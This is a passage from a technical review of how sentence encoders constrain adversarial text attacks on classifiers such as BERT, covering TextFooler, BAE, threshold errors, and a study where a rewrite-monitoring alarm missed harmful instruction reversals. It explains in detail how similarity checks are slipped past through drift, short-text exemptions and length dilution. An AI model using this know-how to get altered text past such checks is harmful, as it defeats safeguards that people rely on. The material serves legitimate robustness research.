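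According to the paper, averaging the seven classifiers' vectors reduces noise, but this would require their coordinates to correspond. The classifiers are trained separately, so the third coordinate of the sentiment classifier is unrelated to the third coordinate of the grammar classifier. A classifier with longer vectors also has more influence on the average. Scaling each vector to length 1 and concatenating the seven would avoid both problems, and the cosine would then be the mean of the seven separate cosines.

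### What the annotators found

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with SPE, USE and BERTScore in turn as the constraint. They attacked classifiers based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, using 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. Five fluent English speakers then rated 100 successful examples per combination for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. Examples with an average rating of at least 2.5 counted as having the same meaning.

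In the table, the first number is the attack success rate in per cent. The second is what Herel and colleagues call the real attack success rate, which counts only examples that kept their meaning. The share in brackets is the second number divided by the first.

| Dataset | SPE | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 68.3 → 30.7 (45%) | 75.4 → 20.4 (27%) | 64.2 → 18.6 (29%) |
| Hateful tweets | 65.6 → 45.9 (70%) | 69.1 → 27.0 (39%) | 65.8 → 37.5 (57%) |
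| Film reviews | 89.0 → 61.4 (69%) | 96.4 → 41.5 (43%) | 92.7 → 38.9 (42%) |
| Yelp reviews | 87.4 → 36.7 (42%) | 90.5 → 7.2 (8%) | 89.8 → 7.2 (8%) |

SPE did best on all four datasets, but 30% to 58% of the attacks reported as successful with it had still changed the text's meaning. On Yelp, USE and BERTScore passed so many texts with changed meanings that the success rate fell from about 90% to 7% once these were excluded.

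Each encoder ran at its own threshold, so a stricter setting could explain part of SPE's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because on offensive tweets the attack succeeded more often with SPE than with BERTScore, and a larger share of its successes kept their meaning.

Strictness also mattered in a second comparison, which used TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with higher thresholds from the *Reevaluating* paper. With BERTScore as the constraint, the attack succeeded on 5.4% of offensive tweets and 5.7% of hateful ones, and the annotators judged that all of these examples kept their meaning. With SPE, the attack succeeded about twice as often, and 78% and 91% of the examples, respectively, kept their meaning. With USE, it succeeded on between 0.3% and 2.6% of texts, too few for useful estimates on most of the datasets. Which encoder looks better can therefore depend on the thresholds,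 so a fair comparison needs results at several thresholds for each encoder.

### Meaning or only the label

A sentiment classifier has to separate "good" from "bad" but not from "tasty", because "good" and "tasty" both indicate a positive review. SPE's scores fit this pattern. Herel and colleagues report a cosine of 0.63 when "bad" replaces "good" in the film sentence and 0.95 when "tasty" does. They present the second score as correct, saying that the meanings are similar. The sentiment is the same, but "tasty" normally describes food, and few people would call a film tasty.

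The accuracy of the individual classifiers also suggests that SPE tracks labels more than meaning. In Herel's thesis, the classifiers reached 95.7% on Yelp sentiment and 89.8% on emotions, but only 56.3% on RTE and 59.5% on SNLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. RTE and SNLI come closest to testing meaning, because entailment depends on details such as who did what and when. Since the classifiers learned these two tasks poorly, SPE has little basis for rejecting a change from "Wednesday" to "Friday".

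The thesis tested SPE partly on attacked texts. Three annotators judged whether the original and the altered text belonged to the same class, for example whether both were positive reviews. On hateful tweets, SPE agreed with the majority in 71.4% of cases, against 54.9% for USE. The later paper gives better evidence about meaning, because its five annotators judged whether the texts had similar meanings rather than the same label. The thesis also reports 67.4% accuracy for SPE on MRPC, a general paraphrase dataset, against 63.5% for the better version of USE. About two-thirds of the MRPC test pairs are paraphrases, so answering "same meaning" every time would score nearly as well as SPE.

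Two of the four datasets in the human evaluation were also close to SPE's training data. SPE was trained on Yelp reviews and on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same collection of film reviews as the Rotten Tomatoes test. SPE's largest advantage was on Yelp. The two sets of tweets are a more independent test. On those, the real success rate with SPE was 1.2 to 1.7 times as high as with the other two encoders.

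For a test of sentiment classifiers, tracking the label may be enough, because the label is what must stay the same. But a constraint that contains a sentiment classifier also brings that classifier's mistakes into the test. If a harmless rewording misleads both the target and SPE's Yelp classifier, SPE's score is likely to drop, and the constraint may reject a genuine adversarial example. The results would then omit weaknesses that the two classifiers share, and the target would look more robust than it is.

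### Why general benchmarks mislead

Morris compared USE and BERTScore on three sets of sentence pairs before attacking them. He measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | QQP | PAWS | Adversarial SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
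| BERTScore | 0.764 | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| USE | 0.827 | 0.608 | 0.635 |

In QQP, a set of Quora questions, pairs with different meanings usually share few words, so an encoder can do well by measuring word overlap. That method doesn't work on PAWS, where USE falls from 0.827 to 0.608. The order of the two methods also reverses, so anyone who chose between them using QQP would pick the one that does worse on pairs like those in an attack.

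Morris built the third set to resemble attack output more closely. He took 1,000 sentences from SNLI and replaced between 10% and 50% of the words in each, once with synonyms and once with antonyms. BERTScore again did better on this set, but it did worse than USE under a direct attack, so the test result alone doesn't make it the safer constraint.

### Searching for antonyms that pass

The direct attack searches for second-order adversarial examples, such as the altered sentence about the seated men. Changing "men" to "women" and "sitting" to "standing" reverses parts of the meaning, but the sentence keeps its structure and topic, and the USE cosine is still 0.93.

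To find such examples systematically, Morris replaces words with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The search succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays at or above the threshold. It may not change the same word twice or replace very common words such as "the". It also rejects any antonym that is much less likely in context than the original word, meaning that its log-probability under the language model GPT-2 is more than 2.0 lower. The method is a beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at each step instead of one.

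A low count of second-order examples isn't enough to recommend a constraint, because a constraint that rejects everything would have none. Morris therefore also runs an ordinary attack on a target model, with WordNet synonyms and the same language-model check. The examples it finds are first-order adversarial examples, because the error lies with the target. He combines the two attacks as follows:

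1. Set a threshold, and record the share of inputs on which the antonym attack succeeds and the share on which the synonym attack succeeds.
2. Plot the antonym share on the horizontal axis and the synonym share on the vertical axis.
3. Repeat for other thresholds. Morris went from 0.75 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.02 for the short texts of SST-2.

The points form the constraint robustness curve. A good constraint accepts many synonym changes before it accepts many antonym changes, so its curve rises steeply and has a large area beneath it. The two attacks don't reach 100% even when the constraint accepts everything, so Morris divides the area by the product of their highest success rates. He calls the result the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS. In his toy example the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 for synonyms and 0.3 for antonyms, which gives

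ACCS = 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

A straight line from the origin to the far corner also gives 0.5. Along it, the two success rates grow in proportion as the threshold falls, so lowering the threshold favours neither kind of change. An ACCS below 0.5 means that, on the whole, the antonym attack approaches its maximum sooner than the synonym attack.

### USE against BERTScore under attack

Morris compared USE and BERTScore on three datasets, with three target models each. USE had the higher ACCS in all nine combinations. With BERT as the target, USE scored 0.730 and BERTScore scored 0.590 on SNLI, but the two were practically equal on Rotten Tomatoes, at 0.383 and 0.382. Morris concluded that USE is an effective constraint and that BERTScore is nearly useless.

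The scores are less favourable to USE than this conclusion suggests. On the two sentiment datasets, USE exceeded 0.5 in only one of six cases (0.511), and BERTScore never did. Morris also found that synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given point, and inferred that most published adversarial examples may be genuine. But these are success rates of two separate searches, so they don't measure what share of an ordinary attack's output has changed its meaning. In the later annotations with USE and TextFooler, that share was above half on every dataset.

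The experiment is limited evidence about other attacks because Morris sampled only 100 inputs per test and the antonym attack had to change three words. He suspects that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words, which would explain its lead on PAWS and Adversarial SNLI. Attacks on short sentences often change only one or two words, so BERTScore may be the better choice for them.

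The ACCS also treats every synonym swap as harmless and every set of three antonym swaps as harmful. In one of Morris's examples, "disgust" becomes "horror", which counts in the constraint's favour although the words differ in meaning. In another, "please those who love" becomes "displease those who hate", where the two antonyms partly cancel each other. An encoder's ACCS can also change with the target model, because the synonym attack has to fool that model. On SNLI, USE scored 0.730 with BERT and 0.678 with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

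The comparison method is more useful today than its results, because USE dates from 2018 and BERTScore from 2019. Morris built both attacks in the TextAttack library with a replaceable constraint, so anyone can run the same comparison on a newer encoder.

### Negation, antonyms, numbers and swapped roles in current encoders

Tests from 2025 and 2026 found similar failures in newer encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the headline's negation. The paraphrase should score much higher than the negation, since people had rated its similarity to the headline at 0.96 out of 1. Most of the general-purpose encoders in the study failed this test.

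The problem is worse for longer sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses the encoder SONAR to embed a long sentence about grant funding. Inserting "not" after "may" reverses the sentence's meaning, but its cosine similarity to the original is still 0.98. A two-word change that keeps the sentence affirmative gives 0.96. A threshold between these values would accept the reversed sentence and reject the affirmative one.

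*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found that both older encoders and large language models are somewhat sensitive to single-word changes. Antonyms and negations increased the angle between the embeddings, but by less than the change in meaning warranted. The paper suggests this may be because the sentences share many words.

Encoders also have trouble with numbers, which an adversarial search can exploit without using antonyms. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on synthetic financial sentences. The encoders generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between a company's market share growing by 2% and growing by 20%.

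Two related studies automatically generated changes that alter a sentence's meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into text. An edit can negate a verb, swap two roles ("The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake"), insert an antonym, or replace a word with a more general one. An encoder fails if it places the altered sentence closer to the original than it places a true paraphrase. Two annotators each checked 200 of the altered sentences and judged that 99% had changed in meaning.

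*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of edits but compares the original and altered English sentences with a translation in another language. Across 14 encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters, negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapped roles, antonyms and more general words were harder, and none of the encoders was right every time.

Negation may be harder to detect when every sentence is in English. In the *Sentence Smith* test, the altered sentence has an advantage because it tends to share more words with the original than the paraphrase does, and a negation changes very few words. Comparing against a translation mostly removes this advantage, because the translation shares few words with either English sentence.

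An attack on an English classifier compares two English texts, so the first test is closer to what the similarity constraint does. *ALEE* still provides useful evidence about length. Michail and colleagues changed one sentence in each text, and in one of their datasets average performance was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. Adversarial changes to long documents are therefore probably harder to detect than the same changes to a sentence.

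### Separating wording from meaning

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measures how much an encoder's score depends on wording alone, which none of the previous tests do. For each of 20 original sentences, Frias generated four kinds of variant: the same decision in similar or different words, and the opposite decision in similar or different words. Comparing only variants with similar word overlap with the original shows whether the score responds to the decision itself.

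All nine configurations of seven encoders distinguished similar wording from different wording with an AUC of at least 0.975. Their AUC for distinguishing the same decision from the opposite one at matched word overlap ranged from 0.440 (no better than guessing) to 0.815 (fairly good). In the hardest comparison, between paraphrases and reversals that both kept most of the original words, the best two encoders (from the BGE and mxbai families) had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90.

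A less careful test would have hidden this difference, because people tend to reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by rewriting most of it. When Frias compared reversals in similar words with paraphrases in different words, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 cases, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase.

Some real systems still use the less careful comparison. Frias also audited a working system that compares rewritten instructions with the originals and raises an alarm when the cosine is below 0.60. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.9608. The lowest cosine among them was 0.832, so a threshold of 0.8 would also have missed them all. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity were even harder to separate from faithful rewrites than negation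 was.

Frias's study is a single-author preprint with ten pairs for each combination of task and variant, labelled by only one person. The confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 1.00 for one AUC of 0.90), so the exact ranking of encoders is uncertain.

### Building a test that resembles the attack

The right comparison depends on the changes the attack proposes. Word substitution produces harmless and harmful candidates with similar word overlap with the original, and Frias's best encoders did well in this case. An attack that paraphrases whole sentences also produces harmless candidates with little overlap. A candidate that reverses the meaning in nearly the original words can then score higher than a good paraphrase, and the test may accept the wrong one even with a strong encoder.

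Running the attack without the similarity constraint can provide a practical test set of pairs with the right kind of wording, which people then label according to whether the meaning was kept. Computing the AUC separately for negations, antonyms, numbers and swapped roles prevents good results on one type from hiding failures on another. The antonym search also tests the encoder on pairs selected to fool it. The AUC only measures how well the scores order the pairs, so τ must still be chosen from human judgements.

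The people who tune an encoder or a rule should not be the only ones who write its test pairs. Frias tried to repair the alarm with a rule that combined the cosine with the share of common words, which he fitted to his matched sentences. The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless changes) was 0.750 on his project's own collection but only 0.533 on texts written in a separate session. Guessing gives 0.5. Replacing the encoder with one of the best from his matched test, while keeping the old threshold, gave 0.433 on the separate texts.

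Further training may produce better encoders. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* proposes fine-tuning on groups of three sentences, written by a large language model and chosen to teach the encoder the effect of negation and hedging. SPE's history suggests that such an encoder may improve only on the distinctions in its training data, so it is worth testing on every type of change. If no encoder separates the pairs well enough, an entailment model can check after the search whether the original and changed texts entail each other.

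### When the target is itself a text encoder

Some attacks target an encoder instead of a classifier. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion works from embeddings produced by CLIP's text encoder, so a small change to a caption can lead to a completely different picture. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attack this encoder, f, by searching for an altered version S′ of a caption S that minimizes cos(f(S), f(S′)).

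This attack can't use CLIP's own embeddings to check that a change preserves meaning. Requiring cos(f(S), f(S′)) ≥ τ would reject exactly the changes the attack is meant to find. The lowest similarity it could reach would be τ, so someone could make the encoder look as robust as they liked by raising τ.

The same problem affects any target built on the encoder that serves as the constraint. Suppose the target computes a score w · û, where û is the embedding of the original scaled to length 1 and w is a fixed list of weights. If the scaled embedding of the changed text is v̂, the constraint guarantees ‖û − v̂‖ ≤ √(2 − 2τ), so

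|w · û − w · v̂| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2τ).

At τ = 0.98, the score can change by at most 0.2‖w‖. Because the constraint itself limits how far the output can move, the test no longer measures only the target's robustness. A constraint that shares part of its training with the target may cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues protect the meaning with two rules that need no embeddings. The first limits the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements, usually to one or two. The second, which they take from earlier work on image generators, forbids changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, one replacement could turn "cat" into "car", and an image generator would then be correct to draw a car.

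The second rule also mattered when they trained CLIP to resist such attacks. Their method trains the encoder to give an altered caption nearly the same embedding that the original caption had before training. Training without the rule lowered accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because it gave similar embeddings to captions with different meanings. Their final model, trained with the rule, scored 72.6%. Its accuracy at classifying news texts by topic rose from 44.5% to 63.2% when an attack changed one character, and fell from 78.7% to 78.0% on unaltered texts. They applied the rule in training, image generation and image retrieval, but not when they attacked the news texts, so some of those changes may have produced real words.

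The two rules restrict the test to misspellings, so it excludes all synonyms and paraphrases. The rules also don't guarantee that a reader can recover the intended word. Testing how CLIP responds to synonyms would require a measure of meaning that is independent of CLIP, such as human judgments or an encoder with different training.

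## Enforcing the constraint while searching for adversarial text

Two attacks with the same encoder and threshold can accept very different texts, because the outcome also depends on which two texts an attack compares, how much of each text it encodes, and what it does with a candidate that fails. TextFooler is the usual starting point for these choices, because later attacks such as BAE copied much of its design.

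### TextFooler's procedure

TextFooler sees only the target's label and confidence scores. It first ranks the words of a text X by how much the target depends on them. If Y is the correct label and F_Y(X) is the target's confidence in it, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting the word already changes the label, the attack adds the rise in confidence for the new label. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Jin and colleagues take the remaining words in order of importance and apply these steps to each:

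1. Find up to 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors, with a cosine above 0.7 to the original word.
2. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and discard it if the USE similarity is not above the threshold.
4. If any surviving candidate changes the target's label, return the one most similar to the original text.
5. Otherwise keep the candidate that most lowers the target's confidence in the correct label, and go on to the next word.

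The attack fails if it runs out of words. According to the comments in the TextAttack version, the code Jin's group released uses a word-vector bound of 0.5, not 0.7.

The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Ranking also helps keep the similarity high, because the attack needs fewer changes to succeed.

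### A worked example

One 27-word review in the paper begins "It cuts to the knot of what it actually means to face your scares" and later mentions an "overwhelming metaphorical wave". TextFooler changed "knot" to "core", "scares" to "fears" and "overwhelming" to "big", and a recurrent network then gave the review a different label.

The table shows one way the search could have reached that result. The order and the confidence scores are invented. The network starts out 96% confident that the review is positive.

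| Word | Confidence if deleted | Importance | Replacement | Confidence after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overwhelming | 0.76 | 0.20 | big | 0.71 |
| knot | 0.84 | 0.12 | core | 0.58 |
| scares | 0.88 | 0.08 | fears | 0.41 |

The first two replacements don't change the label, so the search keeps them and continues. The third lowers the confidence below 0.5, and the search stops.

The neighbours of "knot" may include words for ropes or for the speed of ships. These are also nouns, so they pass the part-of-speech filter and only the sentence check can reject them, which it doesn't always do. In one of the errors that Jin and colleagues list, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence where one man "shows the ransom money" to another.

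Removing the sentence check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average similarity from 0.65 to 0.58.

### How length weakens the check

The longer a text is, the less a single replacement moves its embedding. A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose the embedding of a text is the average of n word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Now replace one word with another whose vector is at right angles to all of them. The two texts share n − 1 words, so the dot product of their embeddings is (n − 1)/n². Each embedding has a squared length of 1/n. The cosine is therefore

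((n − 1)/n²) / (1/n) = (n − 1)/n.

With k replaced words it is (n − k)/n, so a threshold τ allows up to n(1 − τ) replacements.

| Words in the text | Cosine after one replacement | Replacements allowed at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.933 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 40 |

In this model, replacing one word of a 200-word review with an unrelated one lowers the cosine similarity by only 0.005, even though a single word can reverse the reviewer's verdict.

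Real word vectors aren't at right angles, which raises the score. If every pair of different words has a cosine of 0.1, the score for 15 words rises from 0.933 to 0.975. An antonym also resembles the word it replaces, which raises the score further. Other simplifications in the model can have the opposite effect, since an encoder may give some words more weight than others, and in a network like BERT, changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it. The model is useful for showing how the score tends to change with length, but it can't predict the score of a particular pair.

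Morris gives two altered versions of a 22-word film review that allow a rough comparison. The version with two words replaced by synonyms has a USE cosine of 0.96, and the version with three words replaced by antonyms has 0.92. The model predicts 0.91 and 0.86. The antonym version scores lower, but it also has one more changed word, so the gap may have little to do with meaning.

Results from Jin and colleagues also suggest that the score largely reflects the number of changes. Across their text classification experiments, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in average similarity. They took this as a sign that both measures are useful for judging how much a text has changed. It also means that the average score added little information beyond the share of changed words.

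### Encoding the whole text or a window

To counter this dilution, TextFooler encodes only the 15 words around each replacement. In the simple model, a replacement then lowers the similarity by 0.067 whether the text has 20 words or 2,000.

The window mainly prevents the attack from concentrating its changes. With τ = 0.8, a check on a whole 200-word review allows 40 replacements, and the attack could put all of them in one passage. A window check against the original also allows about 40 in total, but only about three in any stretch of 15 words.

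The disadvantage of a window is that USE was trained on full inputs, whereas a window often starts and ends mid-sentence. A window can also cut off a "not" or a name that determines the changed word's meaning. Morris encoded the entire input because both USE and BERTScore were trained that way. His test inputs were mostly single sentences, for which dilution is a smaller problem.

The TextAttack code normally uses a window containing the changed word and seven words on each side. Near the beginning or end of a text, it shifts the window inward to keep its full length. In the worked example, "scares" is the 14th word, so its window runs from the 7th word to the 21st and contains "overwhelming" but not "knot".

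Texts shorter than the window are a more serious problem, because the TextAttack version of TextFooler skips the sentence check for them. In an email quoted in the TextAttack code, a BAE author explains that BAE kept most of TextFooler's settings and used a threshold of 0.1 for short inputs, which almost every change passes.

This exemption probably explains a puzzling result for SNLI, where the attacked sentences average eight words. Removing the sentence check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the average similarity only from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. The length calculation implies that it is more sensitive, and a check that hardly ever ran would have had little effect either way. The nine-word "testify" sentence may have escaped the check for the same reason. Anyone who uses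 these attacks on tweets, headlines or questions should turn the exemption off and encode the whole text.

### Comparing with the original or the previous version

In its prose, the TextFooler paper describes the sentence check as a comparison with the original text, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the current version of the text, which already contains the earlier replacements. TextAttack's implementation follows the pseudocode.

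In the worked example, the search has already changed "overwhelming" to "big" when it reaches "scares". If it compares the candidate with the current version, both texts contain "big", so the earlier change does not lower the similarity score.

In the simple model with 15 words, every replacement scores 0.933 when the new text is compared with the text just before it. At τ = 0.8, the attack could therefore replace all 15 words one at a time and end with a text whose cosine with the original is 0. If each new text is compared with the original instead, the first three replacements pass with scores of 0.933, 0.867 and 0.8, and the fourth fails at 0.733.

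The same drift can happen with any encoder. At τ = 0.9, each step can turn the embedding by up to 25.8°. Three such turns in the same direction add up to 77.5°, which is a cosine of 0.22. If each turn is at right angles to the earlier ones, the cosine after three steps is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The final text fails the threshold in both cases, although every step passed it.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also compared each candidate with the text just before the change. Its stated threshold was 0.8, but the average similarity for word replacements against a BERT classifier was only 0.772 on Amazon reviews and 0.764 on MPQA, a dataset of short opinion phrases. The averages could not have been below 0.8 if every accepted text had met the threshold against its original. The likely reasons are drift over successive changes and the exemption for short texts. The TextAttack version of BAE compares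 each candidate with the original instead, so its results aren't directly comparable with the paper's.

Comparing with the original text is better when the final text has to keep its meaning, and it is the default in the code for TextAttack's *sentence encoder* constraint. If the attack inserts words, positions in the two texts no longer match, so the code must find the original words that correspond to each window.

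### Checking before or after querying the target

TextFooler's pseudocode checks sentence similarity first and sends only the candidates that pass to the target model, though the paper's prose mentions the query first. Both orders leave the same candidates, so the choice affects only the number of queries and the amount of computation. Checking first saves queries, which matters when the target is a paid service or limits the number of requests. Querying first can take less computation if the target is small and the encoder is large, because the attack may need similarity scores only for the candidates that changed the label.

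The constraint can increase the total number of queries even when the attack checks similarity before querying the model. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues' attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per long film review with the constraint and 884 without it. Because the constraint rejected some candidates, the attack had to change 6.1% of the words instead of 4.0%.

The order can also change the result if an attack commits to one candidate before checking similarity. TextBugger does this, so it never tries a second-best candidate that would have passed the check.

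The attack in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* first queries the classifier, then chooses among the substitutions that fooled it by USE similarity. Its replacements come from WordNet and from HowNet, a dictionary that labels words with basic units of meaning. In one news item of about 40 words, replacing "New York" with "Empire State" changed the predicted topic from business to science and technology. A substitution that put "AFP" into the text also fooled the classifier. The attack chose "Empire State" because that version's similarity to the original was 0.9877, compared with 0.9724 for the "AFP" version.

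Choosing the highest score doesn't set a minimum, so the attack still needs a threshold in case all the successful changes have low scores.

### Letting a language model propose the words

TextFooler's word vectors don't depend on the surrounding sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a neighbour of "poor" might be "broke", although "terrible" would fit much better. BAE therefore masks the word and uses BERT to predict replacements from the rest of the sentence. It takes the 50 most likely words, filters them by part of speech and USE similarity, and then queries the target model much as TextFooler does. It can also insert a new word next to an important one.

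BERT's predictions fit the grammar and the topic, but the word being replaced is hidden from the model, so it may well suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". Counter-fitted vectors push antonyms apart, but BAE doesn't use them, so it relies more heavily on the sentence encoder to reject antonyms. USE is poorly suited to this. Herel and colleagues found that it gives "so good" and "so bad" a cosine of 0.90.

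BAE's texts read more naturally than TextFooler's. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Across three datasets, people identified the intended sentiment of 90% to 96% of the original texts, 84% to 85% of BAE's and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's.

BAE isn't always a stronger attack than TextFooler when it only replaces words. On short film reviews, this version of BAE lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may cause fewer errors in a classifier built from the same BERT model. When BAE could either replace or insert a word at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%.

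Insertions also pass the similarity test more easily than replacements. In the simple model, adding one word to a text of n words gives a cosine of √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.968 for 15 words. Replacing a word lowers the cosine about twice as much. BAE's insertions had an average similarity of 0.958 on the short film reviews, compared with 0.871 for its replacements.

Replacing a word and then inserting another beside it gave higher USE scores than replacement alone, but human judges identified the sentiment less often in all three datasets and rated the texts as less natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan see this as a shortcoming of using USE to measure whether meaning is preserved.

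### Training a spam filter against a bounded adversary

A similarity constraint can also be part of training. Benfield and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses the weights w of a logistic regression classifier. The adversary sees these weights and moves the embeddings X of a few messages so that the classifier mislabels them. Each moved embedding must keep a cosine of at least δ with its starting point, where δ plays the role of τ. The learner anticipates this response and solves

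min over w of (max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)).

F is the learner's loss on the ordinary training data and the moved messages together. S(w) contains the adversary's best responses to w among those that satisfy the constraint. If several responses are equally good for the adversary, the learner assumes the adversary will choose the most damaging one.

They tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. For each dataset, they trained on the earliest 2,000 messages and tested on later ones year by year, because spammers change their methods over time. They tried thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and let the adversary move anywhere from one to ten messages.

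The best constrained classifiers outperformed ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both datasets. They did only slightly better than classifiers from an earlier version of the game without the constraint, but their results varied much less across 100 random starting points. Median performance was consistently worst with the loosest threshold, 0.9. Benfield and colleagues conclude that an adversary with too much freedom produces data that no longer resemble what a real spammer would send.

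The comparison with ordinary logistic regression somewhat favors the new method, because the paper reports the best setting for each test year and the new method has more settings to choose from. The comparison of starting points used the strictest threshold, 0.999, which may not allow a sensible rewording, since the paper's example of a reworded spam email had a cosine of only 0.992, although with a smaller version of the encoder. This threshold also kept the classifier's performance closest to that of ordinary logistic regression. Some of the consistency across starting points may therefore come from an adversary that can hardly change anything.

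The adversary in this game also changes vectors directly instead of editing text. The constraint accepts any vector in a cone around the original email's embedding, but only some of these vectors are embeddings of real emails, and nothing steers the adversary towards them. It may therefore choose a vector that is close to the original but matches no text a spammer could write. Limiting the adversary to the embeddings of actual rewordings would solve this, but the search would then have to work with discrete texts again.

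The cosine also places no limit on the length of a vector. The classifier's confidence depends on w · x, which is negative for a message it labels legitimate. Once the adversary finds a spam vector that passes the cosine test and has a negative w · x, it can keep doubling the vector's length, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label without changing the cosine. The adversary therefore has no best response, and S(w) is empty. The solver still returns a classifier because it stops when its progress stalls, but the game as written has no solution in such cases. Requiring every embedding to have length 1 would fix this.

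## Setting the similarity threshold

Few papers on adversarial text explain how they chose their threshold. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* that earlier work doesn't explain, for example, why the minimum similarity is 0.85. Copying a value from an earlier attack doesn't solve the problem, because the same number can set very different limits in different attacks.

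### Published values on different scales

TextBugger uses a cosine threshold of 0.8. The TextAttack library's default threshold for USE is also 0.8, but on the angular scale, and 0.8 on that scale corresponds to a cosine of 0.81.

TextFooler's threshold is harder to pin down. Jin and colleagues call it "preset" and give no number in their paper. According to comments in TextAttack's version of the attack, the released code uses 0.5 and contains a mistake. It should compute the angular similarity 1 − θ/π, but it leaves out the division by π. It therefore accepts a change if

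1 − θ ≥ 0.5,

where θ is in radians. The largest angle allowed is 0.5 radians, or 28.6°, so the lowest cosine allowed is cos 0.5 ≈ 0.878. With the division by π, the same 0.5 would have allowed an angle of 90° and a cosine of 0. Someone who read 0.5 as a cosine would allow 60°. To reproduce the limit that the code really applied, TextAttack uses 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841 on the angular scale.

An early version of the TextAttack paper by Morris and colleagues gives a different threshold for the same attack, 0.904458599 on the angular scale, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.955. This equals 1 − 0.3/3.14, which is what a threshold of 0.7 would give with the same missing π. Two people who both ran "TextFooler" from the library may therefore have used different thresholds.

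BAE's paper gives a cosine threshold of 0.8, but its code builds on TextFooler's and, according to TextAttack, has the same mistake. In that code, a threshold of 0.8 requires an angle of at most 0.2 radians, which is equivalent to a cosine of at least 0.980. TextAttack's comments correctly convert this to 0.936 on the angular scale, but its BAE recipe applies 0.936 to the cosine, so the resulting limit matches neither the paper nor the original code.

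| Where the threshold appears | Number given | Largest angle | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.80 |
| TextFooler's released code | 0.5 | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| BAE's paper | 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.80 |
| BAE's released code | 0.8 | 11.5° | 0.980 |
| Library version of BAE | 0.936 | 20.6° | 0.936 |
| Library default for USE | 0.8 | 36.0° | 0.809 |
| Library tutorial on attacking Chinese text | 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.90 |

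The last row comes from TextAttack's *Example 6 Chinese Attack*, which uses a multilingual version of USE, so even its cosine isn't directly comparable with the others.

The missing π may also affect published results. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they measured the similarity of their finished examples with the same function they used for the constraint. If they did, their average of 0.57 for attacks on BERT with news items would correspond to a cosine of about 0.91.

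Thresholds on single words cause similar confusion. Morris and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating* that some attacks limit the cosine between two word vectors, some the Euclidean distance, and some the squared distance. For vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine of 0.5 is a loose limit, while a maximum distance of 0.5 requires a cosine of at least 0.875, and a maximum squared distance of 0.5 requires at least 0.75. Anyone who reports a threshold should therefore give the formula as well as the number.

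### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues used human judgements to choose the thresholds. They recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The judges rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average rating of 4 ("agree").

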